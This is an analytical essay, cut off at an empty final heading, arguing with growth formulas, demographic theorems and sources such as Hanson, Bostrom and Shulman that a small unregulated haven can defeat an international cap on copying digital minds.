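# Why small leakage defeats a cap on copying digital minds

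## What a cap on copying is, and why it was thought to need the whole world

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. It may be an emulation of a particular human brain, which the literature calls an "upload" or an "em", or an artificial intelligence that has its own mind. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and philosophers disagree about whether any existing AI system is conscious. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) puts the future population somewhere between millions and tens of billions. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a study of expert forecasts, lists cheap duplication as one of the factors that could make that number grow quickly.

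A cap on copying is a legal limit on how many copies may run at one time. People usually want one because unlimited copying could swamp elections and welfare budgets and leave the copies with poor lives. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict the practice, perhaps by making parents post a bond for each child's needs, or perhaps by allocating reproductive permits on a quota, which would in effect be a cap. They reason that if such rules would be acceptable for humans with that power, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds, which really would have it.

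The cap counts running copies, meaning instances of a mind that a computer is executing now. It does not count stored files. Economist Robin Hanson estimates that an em could afford to save an archive copy of itself every five minutes of its own time, or more than a hundred thousand files a year. None of those files thinks, works or votes until someone runs it, and running it takes compute, meaning computing hardware and its power supply.

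Suppose a treaty limits the number of running copies, and its members, whose combined territory is the covered area, hold 99% of the world's compute. One small state, the haven, holds the other 1%. It declines to sign and allows anyone to copy any mind as often as they can pay for it. Leakage is all the copying that the cap does not reach, whether it happens in the haven or in hidden data centres inside the covered area. The haven share, s, is the haven's fraction of world compute, here 0.01. The permitted use, u, is the fraction of the covered area's compute that the cap allows minds to occupy. It is below 1 because members will want to keep some machines for other work, and the cap may require them to.

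The treaty in this example covers 99% of existing compute, but its members may control a different share of the chips that factories will make next year, or of the materials and equipment that the haven would need to expand.

A similar leak already exists for ordinary AI agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out a legal scheme in which every AI agent that another agent creates has its own registration, tied to one responsible legal person. The paper concedes that the scheme does not stop anyone from replicating an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) on hardware outside the governed population. Instead, banks, airlines and other counterparties refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The scheme registers agents rather than capping their number, and the agents need not be minds, but copies can escape it in the same way.

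### Why copying is not like having children

Laws about human reproduction regulate a slow process. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) notes that a couple can produce about one child a year, and that the child takes roughly 15 years to reach sexual maturity. If a state persuaded its citizens to double their births, it would wait most of a generation for the first extra worker.

Copying removes the wait for a new worker to grow up and train. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes how an em can be copied whenever blank hardware is available. The new em starts with exactly the memories and mental habits of the old one and only diverges from there, so a copy of a good contract lawyer can do the same work on its first morning. The new worker therefore costs roughly as much as its machine and electricity, and Hanson expects ems to spend about the same on renting their hardware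 as on powering and cooling it.

Bostrom writes that such a population could double in days or less. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, the essay that began most of this discussion, says uploads could multiply as fast as factories could make new brains and bodies for them, provided someone paid the factories. The difference between these claims matters for a haven, because copying onto idle machines takes only as long as moving a file but stops once the machines are full. In the treaty case, the haven could fill its 1% of the world's compute with minds within days. After that, its population would grow only as its hardware grew. According to Shulman and Bostrom, that growth can continue as long as the hardware's output pays for the manufacture of more.

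A haven that runs as many copies as will fit is by definition limited by its hardware. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* concludes that computing resources are unlikely to be the main constraint on how many digital minds there are, but its forecast is about minds made to meet consumer demand, in a world where most processors are used for other things.

### Counting minds that run at different speeds

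Counting running copies is a flawed measure because digital minds can run at different speeds. Hanson uses "kilo-em" for an emulation that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain and "milli-em" for one that runs a thousand times slower. A kilo-em lives through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.

Faster digital minds cost more to run. *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, from AI Impacts, gives the example of an emulation, Anna, who runs twice as fast as another, Ben. She needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory, because the contents of her mind take up no more space than his. A post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, argues that cost should stay roughly proportional to speed up to perhaps a million times the human rate, and rise more steeply beyond that. Very slow minds also cost more relative to their speed, because someone still has to pay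 for the memory that holds them.

So a fixed stock of hardware can support very different numbers of minds. Machines that run a thousand ems at human speed could instead run one kilo-em or, if memory were not a limit, a million milli-ems. Under a cap of one million heads, an owner could run a million kilo-ems and get as much thinking as a billion people would do. A haven could also cheaply have the largest head count by slowing its population down.

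The remedy is to weight each copy by its speed, so that a kilo-em uses up a thousand permits. Some existing work supports this, although it was not written about caps. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) holds that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, and that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one. If both claims are right, one mind at double speed has as much experience per hour as two minds at single speed. Hanson similarly concludes that one vote per em works badly in elections, while weighting votes by speed seems feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. A cap weighted by speed would need the same monitoring.

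The figures in the later sections therefore count running copies in human-speed equivalents. If minds are of similar size and hardware is of similar efficiency, the number of running copies is proportional to the compute they occupy, so shares of the population match shares of the hardware. Assuming similar size is a simplification. Shulman and Bostrom consider digital minds ranging from the scale of an insect to something with more throughput than the whole human population, and no count of copies is meaningful across that range.

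### The argument that a partial cap must fail

Hanson's 1994 essay imagines that scientists learn to emulate brains before they learn to write human-level software from scratch. The emulated people, called uploads, then compete with humans for work, copying drives wages down, and voters are furious. Hanson reasons that if politicians get upset about wage competition from foreign workers, they will probably be more upset about competition from machine-people with strange values. They might ban uploading, or allow it but ban or tightly restrict the copying of uploads.

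Hanson replied that without a world government or strong multilateral agreements, some country would eventually develop uploads anyway, and the ban would only have delayed the transition. Even under a world government, he added, people might still upload and copy minds covertly, perhaps with the help of cryptography. He also thought the delay itself would be harmful. Computers would keep getting cheaper during the ban, so the change would be more sudden when uploads did arrive, and the first few minds that people copied would have a larger head start over everyone else. He advised governments to tax uploads and copies and compensate the losers.

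This argument is about where the technology will first appear, and it doesn't explain why a country with very little hardware would come to matter. A passage about individuals in the same essay supplies the reason. Hanson expects uploads who are reluctant to copy themselves to end up with a smaller share of total wealth and population than uploads who copy whenever it is profitable. This would happen without anyone attacking the reluctant uploads, because the others would grow faster.

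Bostrom applied that reasoning to states. In 2004 he worried that open competition among digital minds might favour those that had dropped everything humans value, such as minds that work without pause or pleasure, or collections of specialised modules with no consciousness at all. Society could change the terms of competition, for instance with taxes, subsidies or bans that help what he calls eudaemonic agents, which remain conscious and still do things for their own sake. He then asked who could impose such rules.

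Bostrom answers that a local power could control the population within its own borders. But unless its rules also happened to maximise its productivity, rival powers without such rules would outperform it. Selection would then "simply reemerge at a higher level", among powers rather than individuals. The restrained powers would become insignificant, disappear, or give up their restraint. This would happen in the long run, but he adds that the long run may be quite short where minds can reproduce so quickly. A cap could collapse even sooner, while the haven was still tiny, because a government that foresees being overtaken has a reason to abandon its policy at once.

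Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution. In *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), he defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. A world government would usually qualify, and a dominant superintelligent machine or a moral code so widely held that it enforces itself might too. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. Bostrom does not treat a singleton as clearly desirable, because if it goes bad there is no rival to overtake it, no refuge for emigrants, and no better-run neighbour to copy.

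*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) comes nearest to stating the haven problem. Shulman discusses groups of emulations whose members willingly accept deletion for the good of the group. He expects such groups to be far more productive than minds that cling to their own survival. One nation might use regulation to prevent them, but with economies doubling in perhaps weeks, a nation that allowed them could quickly gain most of the world's economic and military power. Other nations would drop their rules to avoid falling behind, or else the less regulated nation would spread its own values as it grew, by force if necessary. The one exception Shulman makes is for a system of global governance that can control these pressures, and he cites Bostrom's singleton.

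Later writers have mostly agreed. Hanson wrote in 2016 that strong global coordination could regulate copying but would need strong surveillance, which is hard to manage. *Futures with Digital Minds* records the view that humanity would need strong coordination to prevent the creation of digital minds whose collective capacity for harm exceeds humanity's, and that this coordination will probably not come in time.

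Bostrom pictures a local power that restrains itself while its rivals may not, whereas Shulman pictures a single permissive nation pulling ahead of others that lack or prohibit what it allows. Shulman's arrangement is the one in the treaty case, but he does not say how small that nation could be at the start. Bostrom evidently thinks the argument holds even if the nation starts with only 1% of the world's compute, since he says of individuals that the fitness-maximisers would prevail even if they started out as a minority. That is true if they keep growing faster and nothing interrupts them. But a haven with 1% of the world's compute faces neighbours with ninety-nine times as much, and they may well interrupt its growth.

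The classic texts are also less strict about "the whole world" than their conclusions sound. Hanson allowed that strong multilateral agreements might be enough. Bostrom counted a stable alliance of leading powers as a possible singleton, which suggests that a treaty covering 99% of compute could also be one if its members could restrain the last 1%. That condition matters because, as Assadi remarks in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, it is much easier to imagine nearly all countries voluntarily joining a world government than all of them.

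### The premises

None of these sources lays the argument out in steps. Applied to a cap with a small haven outside it, it comes to this:

1. Unequal growth: the number of running copies in the haven grows at a faster yearly rate than the number that the cap allows in the covered area.
2. Persistence: the difference in growth rates lasts long enough for the haven to make up its small start.
3. No outside check: nobody stops the haven or slows it down, whether by agreement, by force or by withholding what it needs in order to grow.

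If all three premises hold, the haven's copies eventually outnumber everyone else's, however small its initial share. The reasoning is valid, so the dispute is over whether the premises are true of any likely haven.

The premise of unequal growth may not hold, even though a cap is meant to hold numbers down. Once a haven has filled its machines, it can grow only by adding more, and it starts with 1% of the world's hardware while its neighbours own the rest. Bostrom's exception also applies here. If the rules slowed the growth of the covered area's economy and hardware little or not at all, that area would be much better placed to respond, even with a fixed number of minds.

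Persistence is harder to judge from history. Assadi cites the industrial revolution, during which Britain's share of world economic output rose from about 1% to about 15%. This is a precedent for a small state outgrowing its rivals, and Britain's starting share fits the treaty case well, but 15% is still far less than half. Assadi also points out that a future acceleration of growth could reach many countries at nearly the same time and leave the balance between them much as it was.

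Assadi names three outside checks, any one of which could in principle stop competition from determining the future: a world government, strong multilateral coordination, or a strong advantage of defence over attack. The first two could stop a haven directly. Perfect defences could let a covered area keep its cap, its territory and all its machines, but the haven's population could still overtake the area's own. Something similar happened to the Andamanese of the Indian Ocean. Farming peoples displaced hunter-gatherers from most of the world's arable land, but the Andamanese kept their way of life because for a long time no farming people had ships that could reach them. They still became a vanishingly small fraction of humanity, because the sea that protected their islands did not slow population growth elsewhere.

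Whether that would count as failure depends on what the cap was meant to achieve. Bostrom distinguishes two senses in which one group can outcompete another. It may take the other's resources until nothing is left, or the other may survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but as a steadily shrinking fraction of the whole.

The models in the later sections use a declining-fraction test, in which a cap has failed once the haven holds more than half of all running copies. Suppose the haven fills all its compute with minds and the covered area uses its full allowance. Minds in the haven then occupy a fraction s of world compute and minds under the cap occupy u(1 − s), so the cap fails when s is greater than u(1 − s). With s at 0.01 and u at one half, the haven begins with about 2% of all running copies. The threshold of one half is a convention, chosen because it is easy to compute and because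 a majority would decide any vote in which copies counted equally. It could come too late if governments abandoned the cap in anticipation or the haven turned to conquest before it had a majority, and too early if the treaty's members wanted only to protect the minds on their own territory. The following sections use this threshold to test each of the three premises, starting with how long a haven that begins with 1% of the compute would take to reach a majority if all three were true.

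## How a haven with one per cent of the compute becomes the majority

Assuming for now that all three premises are true, the haven grows in three stages: copies fill its existing machines, then it builds more machines, and eventually it runs short of the energy, land or materials needed to build them. Nobody seems to have published this calculation for a cap on copying, so the formulas and figures below are original except where a source is named.

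### Copying fills the hardware that exists

Bostrom (2009) estimates in *The Future of Humanity* that copying an upload could take only minutes or hours, so treating the haven's machines as full from the first day introduces little error.

With minds occupying s of the world's compute in the haven and u(1 − s) under the cap, the haven's share of all running copies is

s / (s + u(1 − s))

For a haven with 1% of world compute, the result depends heavily on how strict the cap is:

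| Fraction of the covered area's compute open to minds (u) | Haven's share of all running copies |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 91% |

A strict cap can therefore leave most copies in the haven before the haven builds any new machines. Suppose the world's compute could run ten billion minds at human speed. The haven's 1% could run 100 million of them. If the treaty permits ten million in the whole covered area, about 0.1% of what the compute there could run, and the haven uses all of its share, the haven will have ten copies for every one under the cap. By the majority test, a cap fails at once if u, the fraction of the covered area's capacity that the treaty permits, is below s/(1 − s), where s is the haven's share of the world's compute. For a small haven, this threshold is almost the same as s.

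The members could avoid this by loosening the cap. Raising u from 0.1% to 10% would cut the haven's share from 91% to 9%, but would also multiply the number of copies in the covered area by a hundred. A government that wanted the cap to keep numbers down would give up most of what it wanted.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, also count each running instance as a fixed quantity of compute in their model of natural selection among AI systems. The weak point in applying this to a haven is the assumption that minds fill all of its machines, which requires enough demand for those minds. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* distinguishes social roles, such as virtual friends, whose number probably depends on the number of humans, from other roles, such as replacements for office workers or participants in simulations, whose number may not. A haven full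 of workers would have no obvious limit on demand, unlike one that sold companionship, which would run out of customers.

Under a strict cap, the haven could hold a majority even if it used only part of its compute for minds. If minds occupied a tenth of its machines, it would have just over half of all running copies when u is 0.1%, but about 1% when u is 10%.

### The haven adds hardware

Let H be the number of running copies in the haven once its machines are full, and C the number in the covered area. From then on the haven's population grows with its hardware, at the yearly rate g, and the covered population grows at the rate r that the cap allows. These are continuous rates: a population growing at rate g multiplies by e^(gt) in t years, so one that doubles every year has g = ln 2, or about 0.69. The two populations are equal at the time T when

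H e^(gT) = C e^(rT)

Dividing both sides by H e^(rT) leaves e^((g − r)T) = C/H, and taking logarithms gives the crossover time:

T = ln(C/H) / (g − r)

The ratio C/H is u(1 − s)/s. With s at 1% and u at 1, it is 99. If the treaty freezes the covered population, r is zero and the haven only has to grow 99-fold. The table gives the number of doublings needed for leaks of different sizes. It sets u at 1, the most permissive cap possible and so the hardest start for the haven. The last column is for a haven that doubles every year while the covered population also grows, at r = 0.5.

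| Haven's share at the start | Copies under the cap per copy in the haven | Doublings needed against a frozen population | Years needed if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3.2 | 11 |
| 1% | 99 | 6.6 | 24 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10.0 | 36 |
| One in a million | 999,999 | 19.9 | 72 |

Making the leak ten times smaller delays the crossover by only about 3.3 doublings. A haven with a millionth of the world's compute starts ten thousand times smaller than one with 1%, yet it takes only three times as long to become the majority. This is the main reason a small leak is dangerous. Enforcement that shrinks the haven's starting share delays the crossover only logarithmically, whereas halving the growth gap doubles the crossover time.

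Estimates of how long a doubling takes vary widely. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, gives about 15 years for the present world economy. At that pace, a haven with 1% would need a century to overtake a frozen population. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research organisation, estimates that physical capital will double about once a year after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the full range of human work). That would shorten the time to 6.6 years. In Hanson's baseline, as Reason reports it, the em economy doubles at least every month, so the haven would need less than seven months. Cold Takes' *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* mentions doubling times of both a year and a month for an economy that can duplicate people, until it reaches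 its limits.

At one doubling a year, the haven would look harmless for the first few years. Its share of all running copies would be 2% after one year, 4% after two, 7% after three, 24% after five and 56% after seven. The ratio of haven copies to capped copies doubles every year, which adds one percentage point to the haven's share when that share is 1% and fifteen points when it is 25%. A government that waited to act until the haven ran a tenth of all copies would have used up about half the time before the haven became the majority.

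Forethought published a similar calculation for a company, asking whether the leading AI firm could outgrow the rest of the world. The essay supposes that the firm has acquired $1 trillion of physical capital, about a quarter of one per cent of the total, against about $400 trillion elsewhere. Nine doublings would take it to $512 trillion. The essay gives the firm nine months before its rivals catch up in AI, so its capital would have to double every month. The author bets against that happening immediately after general AI arrives, though he later added that he finds it more plausible after a period of very rapid software improvement. As with a small haven, the doubt is whether the firm could grow fast enough in the time available.

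#### What a growing covered population changes

The treaty could allow the covered population to grow, which would narrow the gap between its growth rate, r, and the haven's, g. A haven that doubles yearly overtakes a frozen population in 6.6 years. At r = 0.5, the covered population grows by about 65% a year, and the haven needs about 24 years to overtake it. At r = 0.6 the haven needs 49 years, and if r equals g it never overtakes the covered population.

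At the crossover after 24 years, the covered population would be about 146,000 times its original size and the haven's about 14.5 million times. A treaty that allows the covered population to grow that much hardly limits numbers, although it might still control which minds people copy and on what conditions. Growth on that scale may also be impossible because of limits on energy and materials, which matter later in the calculation.

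Better software can change the crossover time too. Bostrom expects the algorithms that run uploads to become more efficient, which he says would allow faster-thinking uploads on the same machines. Counted in human-speed equivalents, that means more copies per machine. If efficiency improves tenfold everywhere, the haven can run ten times as many minds on its existing hardware, a gain of 3.3 doublings, while the population in a covered area with a fixed head count stays the same. If the treaty instead limits the fraction of compute that minds may occupy, both populations rise tenfold and their ratio doesn't change.

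#### Growth rates that vary

A real haven's growth rate would vary from year to year, but the crossover formula still works if g − r is the average gap over the whole period. Keyfitz and Caswell (2005), in *Applied Mathematical Demography*, show that a population whose growth rate changes over time ends up the same size as if it had grown at the average rate throughout. In their example, a population that grows at 2, 3, 2.5, 2.7 and 2.3% in successive years ends up exactly as large as one that grows at a steady 2.5%.

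That average has to include bad years, which could matter a lot for a population of copies. Lo and Zhao point out that AI instances of one lineage may share trained parameters, infrastructure and computing resources, so a single failure can hit them all at once. In their model, selection favours whatever has the best long-run compounded growth, which may not be what grows fastest in ordinary times. Suppose the haven doubles in four years out of five and loses three quarters of its population in the fifth. It then only quadruples every five years, so its average doubling time is two and a half years. It still overtakes a frozen population, but after nearly 17 years instead of 6.6.

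### The demography of mixed growth rates

Demographers know the general form of this argument as a theorem about populations made up of groups that grow at different rates. Take any finite number of groups. Group i begins with Qi members and grows for ever at its own constant rate ri, so that the total at time t is the sum of all the terms Qi e^(ri t). The growth rate of the total is then the average of the separate rates, with each group weighted by its size at that moment. Keyfitz and Caswell prove that this average rate, written r̄, itself changes at a speed equal to the variance of the separate rates, weighted in the same way:

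dr̄/dt = σ²(t)

The variance is positive as long as the groups' rates differ, so the average rate keeps rising. It can't exceed the fastest group's rate, but it gets arbitrarily close, because the fastest group eventually outnumbers all the others combined by any given ratio. The starting sizes affect only how long this takes. Keyfitz and Caswell add that the equation is one way to derive a version of the biologist R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem of natural selection".

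Their worked example can also be used to check the crossover formula. They assume that the population of the United States, about 200 million in 1970, grows at 0.75% a year and that Mexico's, about 50 million, grows at 3.5%. The formula puts the crossover at ln 4 / 0.0275, or 50.4 years. In their year-by-year projection, the United States is still ahead in 2020, by 291 million to 288 million, and Mexico is ahead in 2021. The combined total in 2020 is 579 million, 100 million more than they get by projecting the two countries as one at their initial average rate.

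The 2020 censuses counted about 331 million people in the United States and 126 million in Mexico. Mexican families had become much smaller, so the difference in growth rates did not last. Keyfitz and Caswell did not offer the example as a forecast, and they warn that their data only illustrate the methods. The example still shows that although the theorem is certain, a projection from it assumes that growth rates persist and can be badly wrong if they change.

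Later mathematical work gives the same result in other forms. *Dynamics of inhomogeneous populations and global demography models*, which extends the theory to more general kinds of growth, states that when the groups are independent, "all subpopulations (except for one) disappear exponentially". Here a group's share of the total disappears, though its numbers need not fall. *Dynamics of Heterogeneous Populations and Communities and Evolution of Distributions* finds that the total size of a mixed population typically grows faster than exponentially for a time, before settling into ordinary exponential growth.

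At first, the haven would be hard to notice in world statistics. If there are 100 copies, one in a haven where the number doubles every year and 99 in places where it is frozen, the total rises to 101, 103 and then 107, an increase of only 7% in three years. By the tenth year the total is more than eleven times what it was at the start. For two groups, the variance in Keyfitz and Caswell's equation is p(1 − p)(g − r)², where p is the haven's current share. It is about 25 times larger when p is 50% than when p is 1%, so the growth rate of the world total rises fastest just as the capped population loses its majority. A monitoring body would do much better to measure the haven's own growth rate from the beginning.

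Two groups are of course a simplification, since some treaty members would enforce the cap loosely and some countries outside it might have rules of their own. Vaupel and Yashin, who study how hidden differences between groups mislead people looking at the whole, consider that nearly all the distinctive features of mixed populations appear as soon as there are two major groups. One thing that more groups do change is the timing. *Introduction to Demographic Heterogeneity*, a set of course notes, describes a model by the demographer Kenneth Wachter in which growth rates fall away from the fastest rate, r₀, in equal steps of size a. A Poisson distribution with mean λ determines how much of the population starts on each step. The total at time t is

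K(t) = K(0) e^(r₀t) e^(−λ(1 − e^(−at)))

and the term with the fastest rate comes to dominate. From this formula, the fastest group's share at time t works out as e^(−λe^(−at)). Setting λ at 4.6 makes that group 1% of the population at the start. If each step is 0.1 a year, the group needs about 19 years to reach half. It would need only about 10 if everyone else grew at a single common rate equal to their initial average.

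So a range of half-compliant countries would nearly double the time before any one place had a majority. This would do little to make the cap effective, because the second- and third-fastest places are also growing quickly. In the same example, the groups at least five steps below the fastest fall from 49% of the population to less than 0.1% over those 19 years.

The theorem assumes a finite number of groups, with a definite share of the population growing at the top rate. According to the course notes, a continuous spread of rates, with a vanishingly small share of the population near the maximum, does not lead to steady exponential growth. A haven with its own territory and machines is a definite group, so this exception probably doesn't apply. The theorem also assumes that the groups grow independently, which is a less safe assumption. Machines and minds may move between the covered area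 and the haven, and growth may speed up with size, which would favour the larger side.

### Growth meets a limit

Exponential growth on a finite territory has to stop. Shulman and Bostrom expect the number of digital minds to grow exponentially or faster until other constraints stop it, and natural resources to become a limiting factor.

Land is unlikely to be the main constraint, even for a very small state. Hanson calculated in 1994 that an upload with advanced mechanical computing hardware might have a body about 7 millimetres tall, think some 260 times faster than a human and use about 16 watts. He wrote that billions of them could live and work in one high-rise building if it had enough power and cooling. A billion at 16 watts each would need 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of sixteen large nuclear reactors. Nobody can build this speculative hardware today, but the proportions suggest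 that a city-state would run short of electricity and cooling long before floor space.

Once both sides stop growing, the share formula applies again, with resources in place of compute. Let s now be the haven's share of the resources that can support minds, and let u be the number of minds under the cap as a fraction of the number the covered area's resources could support. The haven's final share of minds is s/(s + u(1 − s)). A haven with 1% of the resources ends up with a majority only if the cap holds the covered area to about 1% or less of the minds it could support.

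Whether a cap is that strict in the long run depends on how the treaty defines it. Suppose it freezes the population at the number of copies the covered area's machines can run today, so that u = 1 at the start. As the covered area's potential grows, u falls. If the world's resources could eventually support a thousand times today's compute, the frozen population would occupy 0.1% of the covered area's potential, and the haven would finish with 91% of all copies. A haven with 1% of the resources needs a 99-fold expansion to match the frozen population, because with less it fills up first.

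If the treaty instead limits only the rate of growth, the covered population keeps growing until it fills its own territory. Then u returns to 1 and the haven ends with 1%, as it began. The haven might never get ahead. In the example with r = 0.5, it has to multiply by about 14.5 million to draw level, so it can't catch up if it has less room to grow than that. In general, the haven needs room to multiply by (C/H)^(g/(g − r)), which becomes very large as r approaches g. A treaty that reserves a fixed fraction of resources for minds, say half, would leave the haven with 2% once everyone had finished building.

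Ceilings have less effect on timing. The logistic curve is the usual way to describe growth towards a limit. Keyfitz and Caswell write it as exponential growth multiplied by a factor that shrinks to zero as the population approaches its maximum. A haven that doubles every year without a limit overtakes the frozen population in 6.6 years. If the haven's maximum is twice the size of the frozen population, it takes 7.6 years, and if the maximum is only a tenth larger, it takes about ten.

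Keyfitz and Caswell also give good reasons to distrust anyone who claims to know where a ceiling is. Fitting the logistic curve to United States censuses up to 1910 gives a maximum population of 197 million, which the country had passed by 1970. Fitting it to the years from 1870 to 1970 gives 324 million. A different curve through the populations of 1870 and 1970 gives an infinite population by 1995. The biologist Raymond Pearl, who promoted the logistic, thought that technical advances would occasionally raise the ceiling. Keyfitz and Caswell regard the method as largely obsolete for human populations, and useful only where resources determine population size regardless of differences between individuals. Copies that fill whatever hardware exists fit that description more closely than people ever have.

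### Resources that nobody owns yet

A limit on the haven's resources protects the cap only if the haven cannot acquire more. It might buy land or power abroad, or look for resources that have no owner, by far the largest of which are in space. Bostrom and Shulman argue that rapidly growing populations of robots and digital minds would make unclaimed resources much more important, and that a society with access to them could quickly grow to dwarf societies without it. They also argue that most of the solar system's resources and future population lie beyond the Earth, so existing borders and property rights do not provide a stable framework.

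Forethought notes that less than one billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country could collect the rest, and raw materials did not hold it back, output could rise by a factor of a billion. A haven that started with 1% of the Earth's resources would need to collect only a billionth of the sun's output in space to have more energy than all the sunlight that falls on the planet. Nobody can do this yet, and a small state might take a long time to launch its first machines. But once those machines could build copies of themselves from materials in space, the haven's borders would no longer limit its growth.

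The essay is about shares of world output, but it raises an objection that also applies here. Countries might take new resources in proportion to the size of their economies. A country with 60% of the world economy would then get 60% of the solar system, and every country's share would stay the same. Other countries would have a strong reason to insist on at least a proportional share, since they could foresee what would happen if one country took everything. Whoever arrives first may also have advantages, and the essay leaves open how large they are.

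A proportional division does not protect a frozen population, though. Suppose the haven gets 1% of the sun's output and the treaty's members get the other 99%. Suppose also that the members have frozen their population at the largest number that all the sunlight reaching the Earth could power. The haven's 1% is still more than ten million times that sunlight. If the haven fills its portion with minds of the same kind, they will outnumber the capped population by more than ten million to one, while almost all of the members' portion powers no minds. The members would keep their majority only by letting their own population expand into space as well, to at least about 1% of what their portion could support.

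Space could also make a temporary majority permanent. Forethought imagines a country that has reached 90% of world output through a technological lead. Other countries would catch up once it reached the limits of technology. But if it had already taken the solar system's resources in proportion to its output, it would keep its 90%. A haven outside a cap on growth rates is in a similar position. On a finite Earth, it might lead for some years and then fall back to 1% as the covered population slowly filled its own territory. If it claimed most of the solar system during those years, the covered population would not have room to catch up.

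Bostrom and Shulman recommend supplementing the Outer Space Treaty because of the risks of conflict over space resources and of unsafe AI development in pursuit of them. The 1967 treaty forbids states to claim the moon and other celestial bodies. A cap on copying is another reason to settle the rules for space early, because members of a treaty that froze their populations would have little use for their share of space and might be slow to defend it.

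## What sets how fast a haven can grow

Once a haven's machines are full, it can run another copy only by adding a machine or stopping a copy that is already running. A haven that can copy a mind in a second then has no advantage over one that takes an hour. Growth depends on how quickly the copies already running can build more machines or earn the money to buy them.

### The build rate

The build rate, a, is the new compute that a haven adds in a year for each unit it already has:

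a = (share of income reinvested × yearly income per unit of compute) / cost of a unit

Income here means what remains after paying for electricity and upkeep. The cost of a unit includes the chips and its share of the building, cooling and power supply. The haven's growth rate is g = a − d, where d is the wear-out rate. No source seems to give this formula for a haven, so the worked examples are original arithmetic, though some use prices from sources.

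Suppose a unit earns its own cost in a year, its owners reinvest 90% of the income, and a fifth of the machines wear out annually. Then a is 0.9, d is 0.2, g is 0.7, and the population doubles in about a year. The table shows what happens if the price of the minds' work falls and everything else stays the same. The replacement ratio, R, is a divided by d. It is the number of new units that one unit pays for over its working life.

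| Price of work, compared with the start | Build rate (a) | Growth rate (g) | Years to double | Replacement ratio (R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 4.5 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 0.48 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 2.8 | 2.25 |
| 30% | 0.27 | 0.07 | 9.9 | 1.35 |
| 22% | 0.20 | 0 | never | 1.0 |

Halving the price nearly triples the doubling time, because a fifth of the machines wear out each year however little they earn. Running costs make the slowdown worse. If the minds initially earn 1.2 times the cost of their machines and spend 0.2 times that cost on electricity and upkeep, halving the price lengthens the doubling time to 4.3 years, and growth stops when the price falls to 35% of its initial level.

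Present hardware prices give a rough idea of the wages involved. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of essays on how fast a fully automated economy could grow, puts a current eight-chip AI server at about $275,000, or $425,000 including its share of the data centre. Binder relies on Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations a second would plausibly match a human brain, which is close to what Hanson assumed in 1994. On that estimate, the server could run thirty minds at human speed. Working round the clock, each would have to clear $1.62 an hour to pay back the server in a year. Growth would stop if each cleared only about 36 cents an hour.

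Binder values human labour at $30 an hour, so the first copies would be very profitable. But Carlsmith's plausible range for the compute a mind needs spans four orders of magnitude. If a mind needs a hundred times as much compute, the hourly price below which a haven can't grow rises to about $36, and a haven that sold its work at $30 would slowly shrink.

### Why the price of a copy's work falls

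Early profits would not last where anyone may copy. Hanson imagines an upload who works as a contract lawyer and is neutral about whether more minds like hers exist. If someone offers to pay for a copy, she agrees as long as the copy's wages, plus interest on any money it starts with, would give it a life she thinks worth living. If wages are high enough, she agrees even when the copy must borrow to buy its own brain and body, since it can repay the loan and still live acceptably. The same reasoning applies to each further copy, so she stops only when expected income has fallen to the minimum she would accept for a copy.

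Hanson grants that most uploads might refuse such offers, but the few who accept can supply the whole market, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep wages up. Wages for contract lawyers then fall to near the lowest that any capable upload will take. There are more lawyers than before, but many of the earlier ones lose their jobs, and copies of one person make up a large fraction of the profession. Hanson expects wages to fall more slowly in trades that no upload has yet learned, and he thinks large copy families may be at a disadvantage in work that needs diverse thinking. A family might also limit its own numbers to protect its wages.

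Cheap labour has mixed effects on the haven's growth. It lowers the income from each machine. Minds that live on less also leave more to reinvest, but in the example the reinvested share can rise only from 90% to 100%, far too little to offset a halved price for their work. Cheap labour could help more by making hardware cheaper. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) puts human labour at very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital. If copies took over that work and its price halved too, a unit of compute would cost a quarter less, and the haven would double in 1.7 years instead of 2.8.

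#### Which copies multiply

Hanson argues that selection favours lineages with the highest long-run financial return on everything they invest in, including new copies, new skills and even leisure. Uploads who copy themselves simply because they like having many copies would become more numerous in the haven in the short term, but lose to these lineages in the long term. He therefore expects minds to give up luxuries that don't pay for themselves, but not to become as poor as possible.

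Suppose a reckless lineage skips training and starts with 50% more copies than a careful one, but each copy earns a fifth less. The lower earnings slow its growth rate to 0.52 a year, compared with 0.7 for the careful lineage, so the careful one catches up after two and a quarter years.

Hanson also expects attitudes to death to change. A venture may offer a large return even though most of the copies who try it run out of money and face eviction from their hardware. A lineage can take such risks if its members regard eviction as little worse than forgetting a drunken evening. Lenders would speed up this selection by seeking out capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, since they are the most likely to repay. The share a haven reinvests should therefore rise over time, even if its first inhabitants are people with ordinary tastes.

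### How much work a small haven can sell

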